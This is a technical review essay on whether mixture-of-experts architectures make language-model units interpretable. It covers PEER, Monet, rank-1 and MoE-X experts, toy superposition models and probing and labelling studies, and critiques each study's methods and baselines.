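When each expert has 128 neurons, the router can't select one neuron without selecting the other 127 in its expert. If a token needs only that neuron, the nonlinearity inside the expert has to keep the other activations near zero.

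### Retrieving from a million experts

A layer of single neurons needs a very large number of them to match the capacity of a normal MoE layer, and scoring each one separately would be slow. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, solves this with a design called PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), which has 1,048,576 experts of width one. They form a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. A small network turns the hidden state into a query, one half of which gives every row a score a_i while the other half gives every column a score b_j. The expert at row i and column j has the score

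s_ij = a_i + b_j

To find the 16 best experts, the layer takes the 16 best rows and the 16 best columns and compares only the 256 experts where they cross. This can't miss any of the best 16, because if a row isn't among the best 16, then 16 other experts in the same column score higher than the expert in that row. Eight such searches, called heads, run in parallel on the same pool, so up to 128 neurons contribute for each token. If each head selects only one expert, every gate weight is 1, and the heads together form an ordinary feed-forward network of eight neurons chosen for that token.

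The grid saves computation at the cost of tying the experts' scores together. For any two rows and two columns,

s_11 + s_22 = s_12 + s_21

so the scores s_12 and s_21 can't both be lower than s_11 and s_22. Barring ties, a head that selects two experts can never select exactly experts (1, 1) and (2, 2). Several heads together can, but the expert axes are less independent than those of a router with a separate row for each expert.

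PEER was built for efficiency, and its published tests measure how well it predicts text and how evenly it uses its experts. The prediction tests compare a dense model with versions that replace the feed-forward network in its middle block, all at equal training compute. At the larger of two compute budgets, the dense model reached a perplexity of 18.31 on web text (lower is better), the version with a layer of 128 full-sized experts reached 17.12, and the version with PEER reached 16.45. Extremely narrow experts therefore need not hurt performance, at least when only a single layer uses them.

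### Monet and its editing experiments

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, put small experts in every layer in order to make them monosemantic. Each layer has 262,144 experts, with 12 to 24 neurons per expert depending on the size of the model. To save memory, the layer assembles experts from halves. One version combines 512 input halves with 512 output halves:

E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

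The gate weight is likewise a product of one number for i and one for j. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons, but the experts in a layer all draw on the same 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons, as many as in a typical dense network of that hidden size. Experts (i, 1) and (i, 2) compute identical activations and differ only in where they write them. A single neuron can therefore write along 512 directions, depending on which output half the router pairs it with. Another version, which splits each expert into left and right halves, performed better than this one. It averaged 0.478 on eight benchmarks, slightly below the 0.484 of a dense model of similar size.

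Park and colleagues show striking examples, such as an expert for US states and another that responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian". They contrast the "Bayesian" expert with one they label "Bay Areas". But seven of that expert's ten listed tokens are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities from San Diego to Portland, so the label is at best incomplete. They don't report what share of experts are monosemantic.

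The editing experiments are more systematic. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. They then deleted all of a subject's experts and retested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that they divided into 14 subjects. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 percentage points, and deleting the biology experts lowered biology by 4.7. The average loss in the targeted subject was 2.7 points, while most scores in other subjects changed by less than 2. These effects are small, and the 4.1-point loss in engineering is only six questions out of 145. The model is also weak, answering about 35 per cent of the questions correctly when guessing would get 25 per cent.

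The results for programming languages are much clearer. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the Python experts reduced the share of Python problems that the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points. Scores in the five other languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. Deleting the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points, although Park and colleagues deleted more experts for JavaScript than for any other language. They also deleted the 4.1 per cent of all experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic text. This lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 0.93 to 0.77 and left average benchmark performance unchanged.

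The baselines are harder to compare. Suppressing SAE features in Gemma 2, a dense model, lowered scores in nearly all subjects by similar amounts, but Park and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. In OLMoE, a standard MoE model, no expert met their criterion, so they removed the most active expert for each subject.

Each of these edits also removes many experts at once. The chemistry edit removed 30,155, spread over all the layers. The experiments show that Monet's experts fall into sets that serve different subjects, which is useful for removing a capability. They can't show that each expert has a single meaning, because an expert that handled both acids and the names of laboratory equipment would still count as a chemistry expert.

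### Rank-1 experts with cosine routing

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, examine experts one at a time. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers, each with 1,024 rank-1 experts, and they trained them on Wikipedia articles. The router projects the hidden state into a space of 64 dimensions and compares it with one learned vector per expert, called a centroid:

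s_e = cos(Px, c_e)

Each token uses 12 experts per layer, either all at once or in three rounds of four. Cosine scores remove the common-shift ambiguity of softmax routers, because adding the same vector to every centroid generally changes the cosines. Rotating the whole 64-dimensional space still preserves the angles between centroids, so those angles are meaningful even though the individual coordinates are not.

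To find out what an expert writes, Ternovtsii and Bilak multiplied its output vector by the model's last matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. They did this for all 8,192 experts and read the ten highest-scoring words for each:

- About 15 per cent were clearly monosemantic. One expert's words included "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's were European capitals.
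- 8 per cent read one kind of token and wrote another, such as suffixes after verb stems.
- 12 per cent collected very frequent tokens and formatting debris.
- The remaining 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic.

This dictionary depends on the researchers' judgement of ten words per expert. The paper doesn't report how many neurons in an ordinary network would pass the same test, so we can't tell whether 15 per cent is high.

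Ternovtsii and Bilak then checked whether the labels predict what the experts do. Moving the router's position toward the centroid of an expert for time words raised the total probability of such words from 0.17 to 0.49. Over 44 varied prompts, the median increase was 321 per cent, and the probability fell on only one. Steering toward a geographic expert had a smaller median effect, 56 per cent, and the effect for social words was 3 per cent. But moving the position changes the scores of all the experts in the layer, as Ternovtsii and Bilak acknowledge, so steering tests a region of the routing space and not a single expert.

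Other interventions did isolate single experts. Blocking a time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak control because each token uses only 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, which gives a random expert about a 1 per cent chance of being in use. A better control would block another expert that the router had selected.

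The most direct test was to replace the geographic expert's output vector. This lowered the probability of geographic words by 46 per cent on relevant prompts and didn't change it on others. For this expert, at least, the dictionary label describes a real effect on the model's predictions.

None of this depends much on cosine routing. A model with a linear router had slightly better perplexity (32.76 against 33.93) and supported comparable steering, although the reported comparison used time words for one router and geographic words for the other. The remaining advantage of cosine routing seems smaller than Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest. They argue that researchers can read an expert's function from its centroid without running prompts through the model, but a centroid has no readable meaning until someone labels it or its neighbours. The dictionary that supplies those labels uses output vectors,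 which rank-1 experts have under any router.

### One direction and many meanings

Rank-1 experts can be polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe them as "monosemantic by construction", but they class 65 per cent of the experts as polysemantic in their own dictionary. Writing along one direction doesn't guarantee one meaning, since every neuron in an ordinary ReLU network also writes along one direction, and some of those neurons are polysemantic.

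By construction, an expert's contribution is always a multiple of v_e, but the expert can still have several meanings. It can respond to unrelated inputs, because u_e·x is large for many different hidden states. Its output vector can also raise the scores of unrelated words. For example, a vector that points halfway between the directions for "Paris" and "surgery" promotes both.

Meanings can also belong to combinations of experts. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about a research project on rank-1 experts, lists monosemanticity of single units among the goals not yet achieved. A commenter gives the example of one expert that could stand for "dog" when active alone, another that could stand for "cat" when active alone, and the two together standing for "bird". Training that rewards only better predictions would favour such codes, because they fit more concepts into the same experts.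 The project's models run up to 12 experts per layer for each token, which allows many such combinations.

The developer proposes to test for this by checking whether two experts are active together as often as expected from their separate frequencies. The test could mislead in either direction. An expert for "London" and one for "city" would often be active together even if both were perfectly monosemantic, and a combined code could happen to match the frequency expected by chance. A more informative test would check whether the pair's effect on the model's predictions differs from what we would expect from the two separate effects.

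### MoE-X

Yang and colleagues keep the experts wide and try to make the neurons inside them interpretable. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts of 2,048 neurons in each layer and runs two per token. Unlike a standard MoE model, it uses ReLU inside the experts and routes tokens preferentially to experts that would have few active neurons.

Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights that connect input coordinate i to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. A neuron's input then has mean m = Σ μ_i x_i and variance s² = Σ σ_i² x_i², which gives

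expected number of active neurons = D · Φ(m/s)

where D is the expert's width and Φ is the same function as in GELU. If m/s is −1, the estimate is 2,048 × 0.16, or about 325 neurons. If it is 0, the estimate is 1,024, so the router prefers the expert with the lower value.

This makes the router depend on the experts' own weights and removes the scaling symmetry of ReLU neurons. Tripling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output vector by 3 now changes μ_i and σ_i and can send tokens to different experts.

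Yang and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, so they could compare neurons with the actual position on the board. Coverage is the score of the neuron that best predicts each property of the board, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models use the same number of parameters per token, and their losses are nearly equal.

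| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Standard MoE (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

PEER and Monet scored below the dense GELU model, while a standard MoE model with wide experts scored above it. Narrow experts are evidently not enough to make neurons interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the grid of keys is the cause, because it prevents experts from being selected independently. That is plausible given the constraint on s_ij, but they didn't test narrow experts with an ordinary router, which would have separated the effect of the grid from the effect of width. They also started MoE-X from a dense model's weights, which may have helped it.

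Most of the gain over the standard MoE model came from using ReLU inside the experts rather than from the new router. Changing only the activation function, from GELU to ReLU, raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and adding the new router raised it to 0.840. The new router without ReLU reached only 0.740. With ReLU, about 166 of the 4,096 running neurons were active, compared with nearly all of them under GELU. Yet ReLU made the dense model slightly worse, so its benefit seems to depend on having experts.

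On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each of 1,000 neurons, then had the same model predict from each description which passages would activate the neuron. The smaller MoE-X roughly matched an SAE trained on GPT-2 small on this test, and the larger one surpassed it. The SAE increased GPT-2's perplexity on web text from 22.8 to 31.6. The smaller MoE-X reached 19.4, but it used 180 million parameters per token, compared with GPT-2's 124 million.

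### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues go the opposite way from rank-1 experts and make each expert a whole linear layer. Their design, Mixture of Decoders, replaces the feed-forward network of a model that someone has already trained. All the experts share one dense hidden vector z, and expert n multiplies it by its own output matrix W_n. Storing tens of thousands of full matrices would be impossible, so each is a rescaled copy of a common matrix D:

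W_n = diag(c_n) D,  y = Σ a_n W_n z = (Σ a_n c_n) ⊙ (Dz)

Here a_n is the gate weight, which is zero for all but K experts. If no entry of c_n is zero, W_n has the same rank as D. An expert can therefore write in as many dimensions as the original layer, and we can infer almost nothing about the direction of its output from the fact that it ran. For c_n = (2, 1, 0.5), the expert turns a common output of (1, 0, −2) into (2, 0, −1), and (0, 3, 1) into (0, 3, 0.5).

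The formula also makes the replacement layer privilege the coordinate axes of the residual stream, which are not privileged in the original architecture. Each expert rescales the coordinates one by one, and a rotated version of that operation generally can't be written in the same form.

The main baseline was the transcoder, a wide feed-forward network trained to reproduce a layer's output with only K active neurons. Oldfield and colleagues compared it with Mixture of Decoders at equal parameter counts in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Mixture of Decoders preserved the original model's predictions better at every K they tried. It also outperformed transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output.

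It was only about as interpretable as a transcoder. With K = 32, the best single expert identified the topic of a news article about as well as the best transcoder neuron, and better than the best SAE feature. Oldfield and colleagues also amplified single experts and had two language models rate the resulting text for a shared theme and for fluency. The ratings were similar to those for transcoders.

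Comparing at equal K favours Mixture of Decoders, because its K is only the number of experts selected. In GPT-2, a transcoder with K = 32 builds its output from 32 fixed vectors plus a constant. The Mixture of Decoders layer selects 32 of its 21,490 experts, but they all act on the same 3,072 dense neurons. A full explanation of its output would also have to cover those neurons.

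## Evidence that routing aligns units with features

Monet, MoE-X and the rank-1 designs all change the architecture to make its units easier to interpret. Most MoE models use ordinary top-k routing, and symmetry doesn't determine whether training aligns their features with either the experts or the neurons inside them. The evidence that it does comes mainly from a study of toy models and a study of twelve language models.

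### A toy model with a router

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* adds a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Expert e uses one matrix, W_e, both to compress this list into m hidden values and to rebuild it. The router selects k experts, and the output x′ is the gate-weighted sum of their reconstructions. Training minimises Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

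Column i of W_e, written W_i, is the direction that the expert gives to feature i. Its length is about 1 if the expert represents the feature fully and 0 if the expert ignores it. A second measure, dimensionality, is the share of a hidden dimension that the feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has D_i = 1. For three features of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, the denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, so each has two-thirds of a dimension, and the three add up to the plane's two dimensions.

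The paper calls features "monosemantic" when they show little superposition, which its background section describes as a shorthand. A monosemantic feature in this sense need not lie along a hidden axis. Suppose an expert stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both features still have D_i = 1, but each hidden value now responds to both. As with the linear expert considered earlier, only the expert index is privileged, so these experiments can show that features settle into particular experts, but they can't show that features align with particular neurons.

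In a small example with 20 features, a dense model with six hidden values represented 10 of them. An MoE model with six hidden values split between three experts, only one of which runs at a time, represented 8. Features stored in different experts never interfere because those experts never run together, whereas any two features in the dense model can interfere.

### Less superposition, at a higher loss

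The main comparison gives every model 100 equally important features and 20 hidden values in total:

| Model | Hidden values per expert | Experts selected | Hidden values in use per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

To measure superposition in a whole model, the researchers averaged the number of features per hidden dimension over the experts:

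(1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W_e‖² / m

where ‖W_e‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A value above 1 means superposition. For the three features at 120 degrees it would be 3/2. The dense model had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts rose, with the MoE models tending to stay near 1.

Part of this decline may come from the formula, which divides by k. The definition describes p_e both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average gate weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. But the gate weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by k would make the same matrices score five times lower at k = 5 than at k = 1. This problem doesn't affect the model with four experts, where k = 1, and that model also shows less superposition than the dense model.

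The researchers attribute the effect to network sparsity, the fraction of experts that run. In this comparison, however, that fraction barely changes (0.25, 0.2 and 0.25), while the experts become more numerous and narrower. With one hidden value per expert, an expert without superposition represents a single feature, as a rank-1 expert could.

The dense model's reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of every MoE model at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This gap is expected from the last column of the table. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, an input contains about ten active features, and the MoE models have four or five hidden values to hold them. The paper's conclusion that toy MoE models reach "comparable loss" with more interpretable representations is therefore generous. Superposition helps the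 dense model reconstruct its input, and the MoE models get less of that benefit.

An appendix describes a construction that represents every feature without superposition. If at most *a* features are ever active together, each set of *a* features can have its own expert, with enough room to represent them without interference. For 20 features and *a* = 5, this takes 15,504 experts, and every feature appears in 3,876 of them. Each expert index therefore stands for a combination of five features. A smaller version of this arose in training, with two features and three experts of one hidden value each. The best of three models trained from different initialisations had a loss of 0.025. It used one expert when only the first feature was active, another when only the second was, and the third when both were. A model that sent everything to one expert had a loss of 0.08.

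### Gradual transitions between strategies

Elhage and colleagues found that, in dense toy models, as a feature becomes rarer or more important, the best model switches suddenly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition. The MoE study repeated this test with two or three features, one or two hidden values per expert and k = 1. For each combination of sparsity and importance, the researchers trained ten models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

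With a single expert, the sharp boundaries appeared as before. With two or three experts, the transitions were mostly gradual, and one expert tended to represent the most important feature with little superposition. The researchers conclude that thinking of an MoE model as a collection of dense models is misleading.

Two things weaken this result. The models had equal active parameters, so a model with three experts had three times as many hidden values as the dense one, and extra hidden values reduce the need for superposition even without routing. The blurred boundaries could also come from training that sometimes misses the best solution. As experts were added, the loss varied more between neighbouring settings, which the paper attributes to less stable training.

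### Initialisation and specialisation

With k = 1, the router sends input x to expert e if (r_e − r_j)·x > 0 for every other expert j. These conditions define a convex cone, so multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change which expert receives it. It therefore makes sense to say that an expert "occupies" feature i if the router sends it the inputs in which only feature i is active. For larger k, the region of inputs sent to an expert need not be convex. With three experts and k = 2, for example, expert 1 runs for the scores (0, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2) but not for their average, (0, 0.5, 0.5).

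The researchers set the router's initial rows by hand so that each of four experts started with chosen features. When each expert started with one important feature, it ended up representing only that feature. When the first expert started with the five most important of 20 features, it represented four of them without superposition, while the other experts represented none of theirs without superposition. When the sets were random, each expert kept only the most important feature or features of its set. Specialisation therefore depended on the router's initialisation as well as the structure of the data. In these runs, features were active 90 per cent of the time (S = 0.1), which discourages superposition even without routing.

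A larger experiment used 100 features and ten experts with ten hidden values each. Across 100 models with ordinary random initialisation, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition and 387 had exactly one. Experts averaged 0.7 such features out of a possible ten. Starting the router from hand-set groups raised the average only to 1.0.

When an expert held a single clean feature, the router used that expert more often on inputs where the feature was active. In the randomly initialised models, such an expert had 9.6 per cent of the usage overall, 18 per cent when its feature was active among others, and 67 per cent when its feature was the only active one. This usage pattern aligns features with the expert index, and no rotation of the hidden values can remove that alignment. But it covers a small part of what these experts represent. When all features were equally important,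 the experts put every feature into superposition, and the features an expert had initially occupied were only about one standard deviation less entangled than its average.

### A follow-up in small language models

The toy features are independent and known in advance, which isn't true of features in text. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to compare two five-layer language models, one dense and one MoE, with equal active parameters. They trained both on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with shared features. Each feature has one activation but a separate output vector for each model. If the vector is much longer for one model, the feature counts as belonging to that model.

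The crosscoder found 910 features specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. The cut-offs are loose, since a feature counts as MoE-only even if its dense vector is up to 60 per cent as long as its MoE vector. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE model has fewer but more specialised features. Yet the MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, though one would expect specialised features to be active less often. Nobody checked what any of the features represent.

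The method also forces some of the shared features to use the same vector in both models. McCann found that the residual streams of separately trained Pythia-70m models differ by something like a random rotation. If that is also true here, a shared concept should have different vectors in the two models, so the restriction may distort the counts. The crosscoder also takes the output of a whole layer as its input, so it can't show which expert or neuron a feature came from. Showing that features line up with experts or neurons, which is what would matter for privilege, requires measurements inside the experts.

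### Sparse probes in twelve models

Herbst and colleagues made such measurements in six MoE and six dense models. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. (Here k is the number of neurons, not experts.) They took the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. If the classifier works well with k = 1, one neuron is enough to detect the concept, but if it needs dozens, the information is spread across many neurons.

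The 58 concepts comprised 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX (a notation for mathematical documents), 20 properties of program code and 10 properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. Scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

MoE models scored higher than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters in all four categories, and the gap was largest at k = 1, where experts often came close to a perfect score. Model size can't explain the difference, because in the OLMo family, OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of parameters in total and uses seven times as many per token. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. They were lowest for Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of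 its experts, and higher for models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

Unlike the toy experts, these experts have a nonlinearity on each neuron, so their neuron axes are privileged and it makes sense to ask whether features align with them. If the result holds, features line up with neurons more often inside experts than in dense networks. Most of the dense models have the same kind of nonlinearity, so the nonlinearity alone wouldn't explain the difference, and something about routing would have to.

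### The best neuron on filtered tokens

For every concept and every k, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of a dense model and on each expert in each layer of an MoE model, and reported the best. They describe this as a comparison of upper bounds, which avoids penalising a model because someone looked at the wrong layer. But the number of attempts differs enormously. These figures follow from the models' dimensions:

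| Model | Experts selected | Probes per concept and k | Neurons searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | dense | 16 | 0.13 million |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 3.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

The number of probes increases with the sparsity of routing. A larger pool gives more chances to find a good neuron, but finding one is little evidence about the typical neuron.

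The best score also owes more to luck when more probes are compared. Each concept starts with 5,000 tokens, a quarter of them reserved for testing, and an expert's probe uses only the tokens routed to that expert. If the tokens spread evenly, a dense probe has 1,250 test tokens, a Mixtral expert about 312 and a Qwen3 expert about 78. If every probe had a true accuracy of 90 per cent and errors were independent, the best of OLMo-7B's 32 layers would score about 92 per cent on its test tokens, and the best of Mixtral's 256 experts about 95 per cent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, there would be an 81 per cent chance that at least one of the 6,144 experts had a perfect score. Real errors aren't independent and real accuracies differ, so the distortion may well be smaller. But this calculation gives the reported order of the models without assuming any difference between their neurons, and the paper mentions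 no separate set of tokens for choosing the best probe.

The filtering can also unbalance the test data. The 5,000 tokens contain equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but an expert may receive mostly one kind, and the paper doesn't mention restoring the balance. If 95 per cent of an expert's tokens are nouns, a probe that always predicts "noun" scores an F1 of 0.97 without using the neuron. On a balanced set it would score 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and defend the choice as a way to measure the representation on the tokens the expert actually receives. That is a reasonable aim, but dense neurons are tested on every token, so the comparison with them mixes the router's sorting with what the neuron has learned. High scores that result from this imbalance would be evidence that the choice of expert tracks the feature,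 not that individual neurons do.

Running the dense models' probes on equally small and lopsided subsets would separate the two, as would randomly rotating each expert's hidden activations before probing. If the features lie along the neuron axes, rotation should lower the scores at k = 1, just as it lowered the counts of interpretable units when Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activations of an ordinary ResNet-50.

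A good score at k = 1 also doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic, only that it detects the concept being tested. For example, a neuron that responds to both superscripts and cooking instructions would detect superscripts very well in a test set drawn from scientific papers.

### From clean neurons to whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue from the probing results that the expert should be the unit of analysis. They reason that if an expert consists mostly of single-concept neurons, and the router sends it only a coherent family of tokens, then the expert as a whole should perform a recognisable task. They wrote that this "logically follows" in an early version of the paper, but changed the wording to "we should expect" in the version published at the ICML conference.

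The softer wording is right, but even that goes beyond what the probes support. The probes at k = 1 cover 58 concepts, so they can pick out at most 58 winning neurons in a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4.7 million neurons, so the probes can't establish what an expert mostly consists of. Even if every neuron in an expert were monosemantic, the expert might not have a single task. In an expert with 768 neurons, one could respond to semicolons, another to French surnames and another to tax law. Whether they perform one task together depends on which tokens the router sends to that expert, and the probes don't measure that. Several experts often came within 5 per cent of the best score for the same concept, so a concept need not belong to one expert.

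### Automatic labels

The argument for experts therefore depends on direct evidence about them. Herbst and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, write a one-sentence label for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran two million tokens of text through the models in snippets of 32 tokens and scored each snippet s by the expert's largest single contribution to the residual stream:

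score(s, E_e) = max over tokens x in s of g_e ‖E_e(x)‖

The labelling model received 20 of each expert's 40 highest-scoring snippets, along with the words that the expert promoted most strongly at its peaks. A second run of the same model then received the label, ten of the remaining snippets and ten snippets from other experts in the layer, and judged which snippets fitted the label.

Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Answering "yes" to all 20 snippets would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it may seem. Still, for most experts, a short phrase was enough to distinguish the snippets where the expert activated most strongly from those where its neighbours did. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label scored 1.0. Another, in the layer before, completes role-playing game jargon, and its label scored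 0.82.

An average expert in OLMoE runs on one token in eight, so it should take part in nearly all of the 62,500 snippets, but its label is based only on the 40 where it contributes most. Using the top snippets is reasonable because a selected expert may contribute almost nothing. However, the score tests the label only on other snippets where the expert contributes strongly, so a label could score well without describing most of the tokens to which the expert contributes moderately. In the case studies, for example, the router sends the role-playing expert mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and the expert contributes most where specialised terms are about to follow.

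A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label either. One OLMoE expert's label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "kin", whatever the word means. It was also active on the name of a financial website, GuruFocus.

They also analysed five low-scoring labels, and attribute the low scores to the labelling model describing only the most frequent or striking examples. One expert's label, which scored 0.46, mentioned only abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. It missed the beginnings of "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. All of these examples may involve completing a word from its first letters, but an expert with several specialities could equally produce such a mix.

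Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts handle broad subjects or narrow tasks. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes depart from the layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the LaTeX expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. They found a similar rise across the late layers and concluded that experts there specialise in fine-grained tasks. However, splitting a cluster into smaller ones can't lower this kind of score, and any unevenness inside the cluster raises it. A broad expert on biology would therefore show the same pattern if it promoted some biological words more than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the related objection in *SAE Interprets MoE* that, because Herbst and colleagues chose the numbers of clusters by hand, the score shows which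 of those resolutions fits best and not the level at which the model divides its work.

### Trigger words and target words

A label could describe when an expert is active without describing how it affects the prediction. To test this, Herbst and colleagues took ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. They had the language model write 20 test sentences for each expert from its label alone, then checked the sentences by hand. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers then used direct logit attribution to estimate how much each expert in the layer added to the target word's score. This method multiplies the expert's output by the target word's column in the model's last matrix and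 replaces the final normalisation with a linear approximation.

In most cases the matching expert ranked first or among the top eight. On control sentences written for other experts in the same layer, that expert went unselected 80 per cent of the time and had almost no effect on the target.

Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so knowing that a selected expert is in the top eight adds little, and only the higher ranks are much evidence of what the expert promotes. If selection were random, an expert would be absent 87.5 per cent of the time, so an absence rate of 80 per cent on the controls is not evidence of selectivity. The informative result is the contrast between the controls and the matched sentences, where the router selected the expert consistently. The labels evidently predict some of the contexts in which an expert runs. We can't infer how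 many other contexts there are, because every matched sentence came from the label.

Herbst and colleagues didn't change anything inside the model, although they call their test causal. Their attribution method estimates an expert's direct effect on the output and omits how later layers use its contribution. Ternovtsii and Bilak came closer to a causal test by blocking experts or replacing their output vectors, but they used much smaller models with rank-1 experts.

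In their discussion, Herbst and colleagues expect some superposition to remain, possibly between experts as well as within them. They still consider experts "sufficiently monosemantic" for labels to be useful, as a practical compromise between uninterpretable neurons and compute-intensive sparse autoencoders. They advise treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by removing experts and by trying unfamiliar text. In their summary for general readers, they go further and suggest that the trend towards sparser routing makes AI "more transparent by design". Their evidence better supports the more modest claim in the discussion. It comes from models with up to 128 experts per layer, and they expect but haven't shown that it extends to the largest models.

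### Features that belong to experts

Zhuo and colleagues avoid both the peaks and the hand-picked concepts by starting from features. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features each on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a sum over experts, so the activation of an active feature i splits exactly into one term per expert and a constant:

z_i = Σ_e g_e (w_i · E_e(x)) + b_i

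where w_i is the feature's row in the encoder. This split uses only the privileged division into experts and doesn't depend on the axes of the residual stream. At layer 30, the largest of the eight experts' shares in a feature averaged 51 per cent, while the largest gate weight averaged only 23 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert dominates a feature if it provides at least a fifth of the feature's activation, averaged over a large body of text. By that lenient standard, between 57 and 62 per cent of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert.

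This is better evidence than the probes provide that features are aligned with the expert index, because it covers every feature the autoencoder found and every token on which those features were active. We can often infer the expert from the feature, but not the reverse, because at layer 30 the average expert is the only dominant one for about 5,000 features. For some experts, these features share an obvious theme, such as Java and Android programming, front-end web code, or geography and weather.

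## Evidence that single experts mix unrelated features

An expert that dominates thousands of features could still have a single broad subject if most of those features related to that subject. Analyses of three open MoE models in 2024 reached different conclusions about whether experts specialize by subject.

### Topics, tokens and context

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often the router of Mixtral-8x7B chose each of its eight experts for text from different sources. The proportions were very similar for scientific papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they found had more to do with syntax. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In layer 15, consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert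 24 to 28 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024) described a model with 32 experts per layer in which routing seemed to depend almost entirely on the token's identity. The suffix "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it belonged to. One expert most often received "have", "has" and "had", and another "can", "will" and "would". A third received much of the code and mathematics, but the tokens it received most often were "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both.

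*OLMoE* (September 2024) reports that some experts clearly specialise by domain. In the first layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, nearly all tokens from arXiv papers went to one expert, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. Text from a general web crawl was spread much more evenly over the experts. Mixtral showed little specialisation on the same measure, perhaps because its experts began as copies of one dense network.

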